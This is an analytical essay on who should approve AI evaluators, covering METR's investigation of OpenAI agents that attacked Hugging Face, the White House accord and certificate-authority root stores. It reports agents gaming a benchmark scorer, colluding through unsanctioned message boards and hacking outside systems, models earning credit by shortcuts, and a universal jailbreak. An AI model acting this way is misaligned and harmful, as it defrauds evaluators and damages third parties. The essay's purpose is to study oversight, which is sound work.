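# Who should decide which AI evaluators and auditors are trusted

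## What AI evaluators do and what it means to approve one

AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models and report what they find. Some are non-profits, some are companies, and several governments run institutes that do similar work. Auditors check a developer's claims, controls or conduct against stated criteria and give a conclusion that other people can rely on. "Assessor" is the general word for evaluators, auditors, testing laboratories and certifiers. Nine countries and the European Union run a joint network on the science of AI testing. Its guide for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), describes them as crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

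Developers also test their own models, which they know better than any outsider does, but they may be lenient. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, acknowledged that internal testing was then the more mature practice but concluded that it was unlikely to be enough.

A hospital that is thinking of buying an AI model might read a favourable outside report that the developer published with it. The hospital is a relying party, someone who acts on an assessor's findings. It would want to know whether the report's author was competent, whether the developer let the author see enough, and whether the author could have objected in public.

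An evaluator's skill greatly affects the result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model's hacking ability and made it look safer.

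*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send queries to a model and read the replies. Contracts were usually confidential, and some developers used outside evaluators without naming them.

The developer may also hold a veto over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that require outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published on those terms, including the evaluation group METR on GPT-5. Readers cannot tell how many reports, if any, OpenAI has rejected.

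Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Lama Ahmad, then OpenAI's red-teaming lead, said there was no clear framework for telling which evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. A team that is very good at testing a model's hacking skills may know nothing about virology, so a general seal of approval would not help the hospital much.

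### Four kinds of assessment

A capability test measures how well a model does on a set of tasks. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can finish with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned credit on some tasks by taking shortcuts instead of doing the intended work. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted those successes.

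In a red-team exercise, testers attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 this way, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew prohibited cyber content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. Testers can more or less prove a finding like this by showing the developer that the attack works. But if a red team finds nothing, either the safeguards are strong or the team was weak, and the reader of a favourable report has to trust that the team was capable.

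An audit compares what an organisation does or claims with criteria set in advance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a scorecard that the researchers Radiya-Dixit and Neff used to judge how three UK police forces had disclosed their trials of facial recognition. It matters a lot who writes the criteria. NTIA observed that audits need criteria for the auditor as well as for the audit. Its list of audit questions starts with whether a system is fit for its purpose and performs as its maker claims. Audits also vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit to have a graded "AI Assurance Level".

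Certification summarises an evaluation in a statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A buyer of a certified hiring tool could look for the certificate and skip the test results. Certification is still mostly hypothetical in the literature that Davis and colleagues read. One of their examples is a 2021 paper by Kazim and colleagues, which outlines how a regulator could audit a hiring algorithm from end to end.

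People use all these labels loosely, and the same review offers some evidence of this. It is a scoping review, which maps what a body of literature contains. Davis and colleagues looked for work on system integration audits, which examine how an AI model works together with the software, people and other systems around it. Such an audit might check whether doctors properly fold a diagnostic tool's advice into their triage. From 4,259 documents, Davis and colleagues kept 58. Only 44.8% of the 58 use the term "auditor" directly, and over half specify no auditor role. In 65.5%, the researchers conceptualise or propose an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one.

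Nearly three quarters of the 58 take an internal approach, in which people inside the organisation do much of the checking. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Outside auditors had trouble getting access to systems. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues audited only one product of the hiring platform Pymetrics because they could not get access to its other tools. At the drug company AstraZeneca, external partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

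The reviewers deliberately used a broad definition of an audit, and they searched mostly academic databases in November 2024, so their percentages describe research papers better than the commercial testing of 2026. Still, their conclusion that most of this work looks more like evaluation than formal auditing seems fair. That is an awkward starting point for anyone who wants to approve AI auditors, especially since half of the papers do not identify the auditor.

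### Two levels of trust

Anyone who relies on an outside report trusts both the assessor's judgement of the developer and somebody's judgement of the assessor, even if that second judgement was only a decision to hire it. The approving body is whoever makes the second judgement. It decides whether an assessor's findings may count, and it can later reverse that decision. A regulator, a large customer or a company that makes web browsers can be an approving body. In AI, the developer often is, which is odd because the developer is also being tested.

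Accreditation is the most formal kind of approval, in which an authoritative body finds that an assessor is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. Testing laboratories in many industries are subject to accreditation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), a national accreditation body attests that a laboratory, inspector or certifier meets the requirements for one specific activity. A laboratory accredited to test toys would need a new decision before it could claim accreditation for lifts.

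Approving an evaluator does not guarantee the quality of any single report. A first-rate evaluator with three days and no access to the model's internals will probably still write a thin one. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, applies to individual evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard covers whether the evaluator had enough access, resources and freedom of analysis, and whether the methods were open. A careful reader relying on a report would want to know both that the evaluator is good and that the developer gave it a fair chance.

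### How the regress ends

If assessors need a body to approve them, that body presumably needs its own approver, and so on. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), and conceded that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He also observed that many rules hold up reasonably well in practice, so something must end the chain.

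Law is one place where the chain of oversight can end. Each EU member state appoints a single national accreditation body, monitors it regularly and must ensure that it corrects any failings. The state answers to voters, whom Hurwicz treated as the top level of guard because they can remove officials who tolerate bad supervision. This check may be weak, since accreditation rarely decides elections.

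Hurwicz also imagined guards in a circle, each watched by another, so that nobody needs to be at the top. European law has a similar arrangement, in which national accreditation bodies evaluate one another under a common European organisation that publishes the outcome. Passing is valuable because authorities in the other member states must then accept the body's certificates. But the arrangement works only if the evaluations are rigorous, and reviewers who expect to be evaluated by the same colleagues next year have a reason to be lenient.

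Reputation can also help keep evaluators honest. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. He thought it reasonable to attribute the sting to the officials' self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers. An evaluator with a reputation to lose has a comparable motive, because a single exposed whitewash could drive away every client who wants the public to believe the results. But this works only if whitewashing can be exposed and the evaluator is publicly known. The anonymous evaluators whom Brundage and colleagues came across have no public reputation at stake.

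Readers have less need to trust an evaluator when they can check the evidence themselves. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which system they tested, with what budget and by what methods, and how they looked for cheating or deliberate underperformance by the model. Another team could then repeat much of the work. But some details have to stay private. According to the UK AISI's summary of an essay by Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological hazards, along with insights into jailbreaks. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, since developers may train later models on the answers, and NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private lowers this risk. Open evidence is therefore scarcest on the dangers that people most want checked, so readers still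 have to trust someone else's judgment about them.

### Independence, capture and concentration

Independence is freedom from financial, organisational and personal ties that could bias an assessor's judgement. Money is the obvious tie. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. That is a safeguard, but the developer can still give the next contract to somebody else, so an assessor who wants more work has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

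Adan and colleagues also require an independent evaluator to have the means to run and repeat its tests and to keep operating over time. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The published report credits the Kenyan staff as co-authors, but it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone, so co-authorship is weak evidence of control over the work.

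Capture happens when an assessor or approving body comes to favour the interests of those it should be checking, and it can happen without a corrupt bargain. Adan and colleagues borrow the idea of "structural capture" from a 2021 essay by Meredith Whittaker, in which researchers who depend on a company's computers and models feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody asks them to. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, told the 2024 workshop that auditors also lack protection against retaliation, according to Stanford HAI. An approving body could also come to favour developers if, for example, they funded it and filled its board. The European Union guards against one form of capture by barring national accreditation bodies from selling consultancy to the bodies they accredit or holding any financial interest in them.

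Concentration means depending on so few assessors or approving bodies that losing or disciplining one would be disruptive. For example, if only two evaluators could competently test whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, suspending one for sloppy work would leave the other with a monopoly and a long queue. The approving body would therefore hesitate to suspend either one, and both evaluators would know this.

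Some concentration is deliberate. The EU allows one national accreditation body per country and forbids these bodies to compete, which makes it hard for a laboratory to shop around for a lenient one. This also creates heavy dependence on a single office, although a laboratory may apply abroad if its own national body has not passed peer evaluation for the relevant activity.

### Admission, monitoring and removal

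An approving body makes decisions about admitting, monitoring and removing assessors. Admission means accepting an assessor for a particular scope of work, based on some evidence. The body then monitors whether the assessor still deserves approval, and removes it if it doesn't.

The EU regulation deals with all of them in one article. The accreditation body examines an applicant's competence for a specific activity and issues a certificate if satisfied. It must then monitor the holder and restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate within a reasonable time if the holder loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations. Member states must provide a route of appeal. A separate rule requires different people to carry out the assessment and decide on the accreditation.

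Removal is probably the hardest of these in practice, because it makes enemies and leaves a gap where assessors are scarce. Voluntary AI testing of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe has no such procedure. A developer can invite an evaluator, decide how much it may see, and not invite it again.

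## Evaluators chosen by the developer

Where no outside body approves AI evaluators, the developer approves them by inviting them. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate a hacking incident that its models had caused. That September, six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, with no rule about whom they could pick.

### METR and the Hugging Face incident

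The incident began while OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that act on their own using software tools, and meant each to work in isolation. Some agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, and began to coordinate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. These figures come from the outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

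OpenAI itself asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who joined under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, sixteen days after the attack ended, and started work at its offices that evening. The planned two days on site grew to six over three visits, and the report came out on 26 August.

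The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had published in a post on how such investigations could work. OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. It's a reasonable question, though the answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

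OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators' analysis supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check the start. The period left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The parties also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company was handling the aftermath. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably care more about those two questions than about most of the seven.

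Within these limits, the team had good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not query the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers from that model too. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. METR's standard for a thorough investigation is higher. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for signs of earlier incidents.

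Access also improved as the work went on. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. They then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This was a sensible way to test evidence the developer had selected, but it only worked within the dates OpenAI had chosen.

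In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period, whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether the two groups had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation.

### Who paid and who could edit

METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models. The team spent roughly $400,000 worth in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. That was far more than three people could read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so one of the models under investigation was reviewing the evidence. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they took some time to catch errors made by their analysis agents, and they expect that other errors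 remain.

METR could spend the credits only on the work, so they didn't enrich it, but they made the size of the investigation depend on OpenAI's generosity. A rich evaluator could have bought the credits, but some of what the team needed was not for sale. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had at first blocked its work on hacking material. Wijk and colleagues call the removal of the filters crucial.

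OpenAI also had a lot of control over publication. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. It also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

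METR protects its independence mainly by refusing payment and disclosing the limits on its work. It got OpenAI to agree at the outset that it could describe the terms of the engagement. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The investigators put curly braces around reasoning they had to paraphrase and wrote "OpenAI stated" where they relied on the company's word, so readers can see fairly well where METR's own knowledge stops. These measures don't give METR more access, but they make it harder for a developer to present a narrow investigation as a broad one. They may also help during the work, since a limitation stated in a draft led OpenAI to hand over the larger dataset.

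### The October dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company also depends on the employees who talk to it. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies one of them, Tomek Korbak, as METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The other two were Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

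OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their dealings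 with METR and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak is describing a private conversation. An employee may also have broken a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. Either way, the dismissals probably make OpenAI's remaining staff more careful about what they tell outsiders. That would be a loss, because Wijk and colleagues had found it helpful to talk to researchers who were open with them.

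The worst fear in the letter has not come true so far. METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring later in October, and in November OpenAI gave METR another role inside the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start".

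The signatories agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of controls and auditing. The developer monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. In Mascellino's summary, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure problems get fixed.

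The accord included no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer in the accord | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
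| Internal checking team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that there is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor had looked at anything. Oddly, the deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards for the controls it will assess, and the developer writes those standards.

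It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. In the Fortune opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she stands to gain if companies have to hire accredited assessors. Fortune discloses this above the article.

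Desai's description of the gap seems right regardless of her motive, but her remedies deserve more caution. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Depending on their wording, the qualifications could favour established assurance firms over small research groups like METR. Desai does say that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are necessary, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

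### OpenAI's first appointments

On 16 November, before the companies agreed the December dates, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four outside groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols for the work cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, among other things.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are credible choices and that OpenAI is plausibly right to say they meet its commitments under the accord. But on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes that the November programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new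 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research's terms give an idea of what OpenAI is offering. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access", according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo also secured the right, which it considers essential, to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly. METR negotiated similar terms in July, but for days rather than months.

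Apollo has worked with OpenAI before. Among other projects, it stress-tested training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. Desai warns about assessors who helped design the controls they later review. Her warning applies only weakly here, because Apollo describes its part as testing. Still, an evaluator who has helped a company improve its methods may find it awkward to report later that those methods failed.

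The developer also influences the criteria. In September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for how to do it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

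### Is the developer's choice good enough?

Speed is a good argument for letting developers choose their evaluators. The METR team started work within hours of agreeing terms, while OpenAI was still investigating the incident. The team's report came out four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's. An approving body with application forms and an appeals procedure would have struggled to act as quickly, unless it had approved METR in advance.

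Developers can also offer access that outsiders can't get in any other way. In experiments reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of this access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each one had access to, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. For catching language models lying, access to one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the model's processing, was crucial, but more layers added little.

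The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had built themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. But the pattern is uncomfortable for supporters of developer choice. An outsider with enough queries can apparently do a decent fairness audit without much help from the company. Auditors most need the company's cooperation when they are checking whether it is cheating.

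Few people have the expertise to investigate a thousand cooperating AI agents, and developers are well placed to know who those people are. The four groups OpenAI has chosen so far are hard to fault on competence, and all have reputations to lose. A strict approving body might have excluded some of them for lacking formal qualifications, which don't yet exist for this work.

But a developer that picks evaluators well once may not do so again. It may drop a difficult evaluator without intending any harm, because people naturally prefer colleagues they found constructive. Outsiders don't see the evaluators the company passed over. Experimental evidence from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters.

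Developers can also keep an investigation away from the most awkward questions. METR's report details what the agents did, and METR was free to reach unflattering conclusions about the models' behaviour, but it had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A customer could easily mistake findings about the models' behaviour for a judgment on the safeguards, especially from a headline about an independent investigation.

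The best evidence that evaluators fear losing access comes from METR. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. There is no sign that OpenAI threatened them, and they were partly concerned that fewer invitations would leave the public knowing less. The facts in the report are probably sound, but whatever the motive, it may well be gentler than one by an investigator who didn't depend on future invitations.

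A legal duty to have an auditor, such as Illinois's mandate, would reduce this pressure somewhat, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by going without one. The developer could still switch to a milder auditor unless the law also addressed who chooses.

METR is close to the best case for developer choice. It is well known, turns down fees and publishes the limits of its own work. The accord extends developer choice to six companies without requiring their evaluators to meet any of these standards. A company could hire an obscure firm on a narrow contract and have it report to the board committee. If nobody outside the company read the report, the firm's public reputation would do very little to keep it honest.

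## How web browsers decide which certificate authorities to trust

Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has had a formal policy for these decisions since November 2005, according to its *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. Mozilla and other browser makers have since stopped trusting several authorities, mostly in public, so this is a rare case where outsiders can see how an approving body responds when an assessor fails to do its job.

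### What a certificate authority does

A browser encrypts its traffic with a bank's website so that nobody in between can read it, but this doesn't help if the browser has connected to an impostor. Somebody who controls the wifi in a café could intercept the request, offer their own cryptographic key and pose as the bank. To prevent this, the real site sends a certificate, a digitally signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for an agreed change to a page on the site.

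A browser comes with a root store, a list of root certificates belonging to the authorities its maker has approved. An authority uses its root to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign certificates for websites. The browser follows the signatures back from a website's certificate until it reaches a root in its store. If it can't find one, it shows a full-page warning, and many visitors presumably leave.

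The certificate authority is therefore an assessor, the browser maker is the approving body, and the person visiting the bank is the relying party. Auditors check the authorities, and the browser maker also has to decide which auditors to trust.

The system is weak because an authority in the root store can normally sign a certificate for any website. Even if a bank chooses its own authority carefully, an attacker can get a certificate for the bank's site by fooling or breaking into any of the others. In March 2015 Google discovered unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. A company called MCS Holdings apparently held the intermediate certificate used to sign them, which the Chinese authority CNNIC had issued. Langley (2015) explained in *Maintaining digital certificate security* that almost all browsers and operating systems would have trusted the certificates, because every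 major root store included CNNIC. Chrome on most platforms and recent versions of Firefox would have rejected them, but only because they had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites use. Sites that were not on such a list, such as a small bank's, did not have this protection.

### Applying to join a root store

A new authority that wants Firefox and Chrome to accept its website certificates has to start preparing long before it applies. An auditor must watch it generate its root key, and from then on it needs audits with no gaps between them. Both browser makers want the key to be no more than five years old at the time of application. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) also requires the authority to complete at least one full audit before it applies. That audit should cover at least 180 days, so a newcomer usually spends about half a year under audit before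 Google will consider it.

The authority then enters its details in the Common CA Database, which several root store operators share. The database's policy, CCADB (2026), requires the authority to publish its audit statements and a document describing how it checks applicants and issues certificates. From July 2027, Mozilla will not allow authorities to write in this document that they do something "periodically" or "promptly" if they could reasonably give a number. The authority also has to run public test websites and renew the sites' certificates by an automated method at least every 30 days.

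The audit follows one of two sets of criteria. Accountants mostly use WebTrust, and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountancy body, lists the firms enrolled to do WebTrust audits. The other set comes from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and Mozilla requires ETSI auditors to belong to a council of accredited assessment bodies. Browser makers thus use other organisations' lists of approved auditors but make the final decision themselves. Mozilla can refuse an auditor who meets the formal qualifications or accept one who doesn't, and Google accepts ETSI audits only at its discretion.

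CCADB requires an audit statement to describe the audit team's experience and the rules that bind the team to be independent. The statement must also list the locations the team did and did not audit, and cover every incident that occurred or remained open during the period. Auditors may not soften a breach by calling it a "recommendation" or an "observation". However, an unfavourable finding is not generally a reason to remove an authority. This seems wise, because an authority that expected removal after one bad report would have a strong reason to look for a more lenient auditor.

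Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) describes how Google handles an application. Staff first check that it is complete and meets the minimum requirements. After a public discussion, they review everything in detail, including the points raised there. Google then tells the applicant its decision, and adds successful applicants' root certificates to Chrome about once a quarter. Mozilla also decides through a public process, and does not charge applicants.

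An authority can meet all the rules and still be rejected. It has to show that its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it, and Google only includes authorities that offer a broad service to browser users. This makes some sense, because each additional authority is one more that an attacker could break into, and one with only a handful of customers offers little in return. But the test is vague enough that a rejected applicant would struggle to show that Google had treated it unfairly. Neither Google nor Mozilla has to explain its decision. An applicant to Mozilla can appeal, but only to a committee of Firefox's own technical leaders.

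### Audits, incident reports and public logs

Authorities must have a full audit every year while they remain in the root store. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that the usual audit reports give browser makers only a limited view of the controls an authority uses and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, authorities that issue certificates for websites will therefore also need a "Detailed Controls Report", which describes each test and its result.

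These reports will stay confidential, and Mozilla expects to read them only when it has a reason, such as an incident. But it requires an authority to hand over its latest report within 30 days of a request, and forbids any agreement between the authority and its auditor that would prevent this. So for most of the past twenty years, Mozilla has had to take the auditors' conclusions largely on trust.

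Incident reports cover some of what audits miss. When an authority breaks a rule, however trivial the breach seems, it must report it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. It must explain the cause, say what it will change and answer questions. Researchers and rival authorities can read the reports, and some are good at spotting a weak explanation. Over several years, the reports also show whether an authority keeps its promises, which a single audit can't.

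The third source of evidence is Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that anyone can search. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which the authority normally includes in the final certificate. Chrome and desktop Firefox check that certificates have been through this process. Since 15 June 2026, Google has also required authorities to log every preliminary certificate before they issue the final one.

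Logging makes a bad certificate hard to hide, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. A bank can search the logs for its own domain name, and if it finds a certificate it never ordered, it knows that something is wrong. The bank can do this without understanding the authority's internal controls or trusting the authority's auditor. But someone has to check the logs, and a small business may never do so.

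### DigiNotar and the cost of complete removal

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google and many other sites. Somebody used one to intercept a Chrome user's connection to Google, as Mozilla (2011) reported on 30 August when it removed DigiNotar's root. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) adds that DigiNotar had found some of the fraudulent certificates six weeks earlier and had not disclosed them, even though one was for Mozilla's add-ons site. DigiNotar eventually confirmed more than 200 fraudulent certificates, but the attackers had issued others without proper logging, so nobody could list them all for blocking.

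Mozilla therefore stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, including those of honest websites. At first it exempted government certificates at the request of the Dutch government's computer emergency team, which believed that the attackers had not reached the part of DigiNotar that issued them. Within days the government had audited DigiNotar and withdrawn its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

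Deleting DigiNotar's root may not have been enough to stop browsers trusting its certificates, because another authority might have signed them too, giving a browser a second route to a root it still accepted. Mozilla (2011) prevented this on 6 September by setting Firefox to explicitly reject DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates. Microsoft also removed DigiNotar from Windows, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

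Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had also issued bad certificates. Mozilla kept it in the root store because Comodo had detected the problem, contained it and reported it immediately. That gives other authorities a good reason to report their own mistakes. But some readers of Mozilla's announcement suspected that Mozilla had kept Comodo because it was too big to remove. One of them suggested blocking certificates by date range instead, and a developer replied that something similar was already on the way.

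### WoSign, StartCom and a rejected auditor

Browser makers used a cut-off date against WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, in 2016. On 17 August, the software-hosting site GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google, Mozilla and outside researchers then investigated in public and found many more problems, according to Google's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016).

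WoSign's most serious problem was backdating certificates. Authorities had to stop issuing certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing cryptographic algorithm, by 1 January 2016, and browsers were blocking any with a later date. WoSign kept issuing them in January but dated them December. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes one certificate dated 20 December 2015 that contained a Certificate Transparency log timestamp from 18 January 2016. The timestamp has to exist before the authority can sign a certificate containing it, so the December date was false. Mozilla had this kind of proof for three certificates. It thought the true number was probably about 67, but had only circumstantial evidence for the rest.

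WoSign had also bought another authority, StartCom, without telling Mozilla. Representatives of both companies denied the purchase and the backdating until the evidence became overwhelming. Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that Firefox would reject any certificate from either authority dated after 21 October 2016. Websites with older certificates could keep using them for the time being while they looked for another authority.

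Accepting only older certificates was much easier on websites, but a certificate authority writes the dates on its own certificates, and WoSign had just shown that it would lie about them. Mozilla could only threaten to remove WoSign immediately and permanently if it discovered more backdating. Google was more cautious. Chrome would accept older certificates for a while, but only if they met its logging rules or belonged to domains on a list of known customers, so it could still reject the certificates of some innocent sites.

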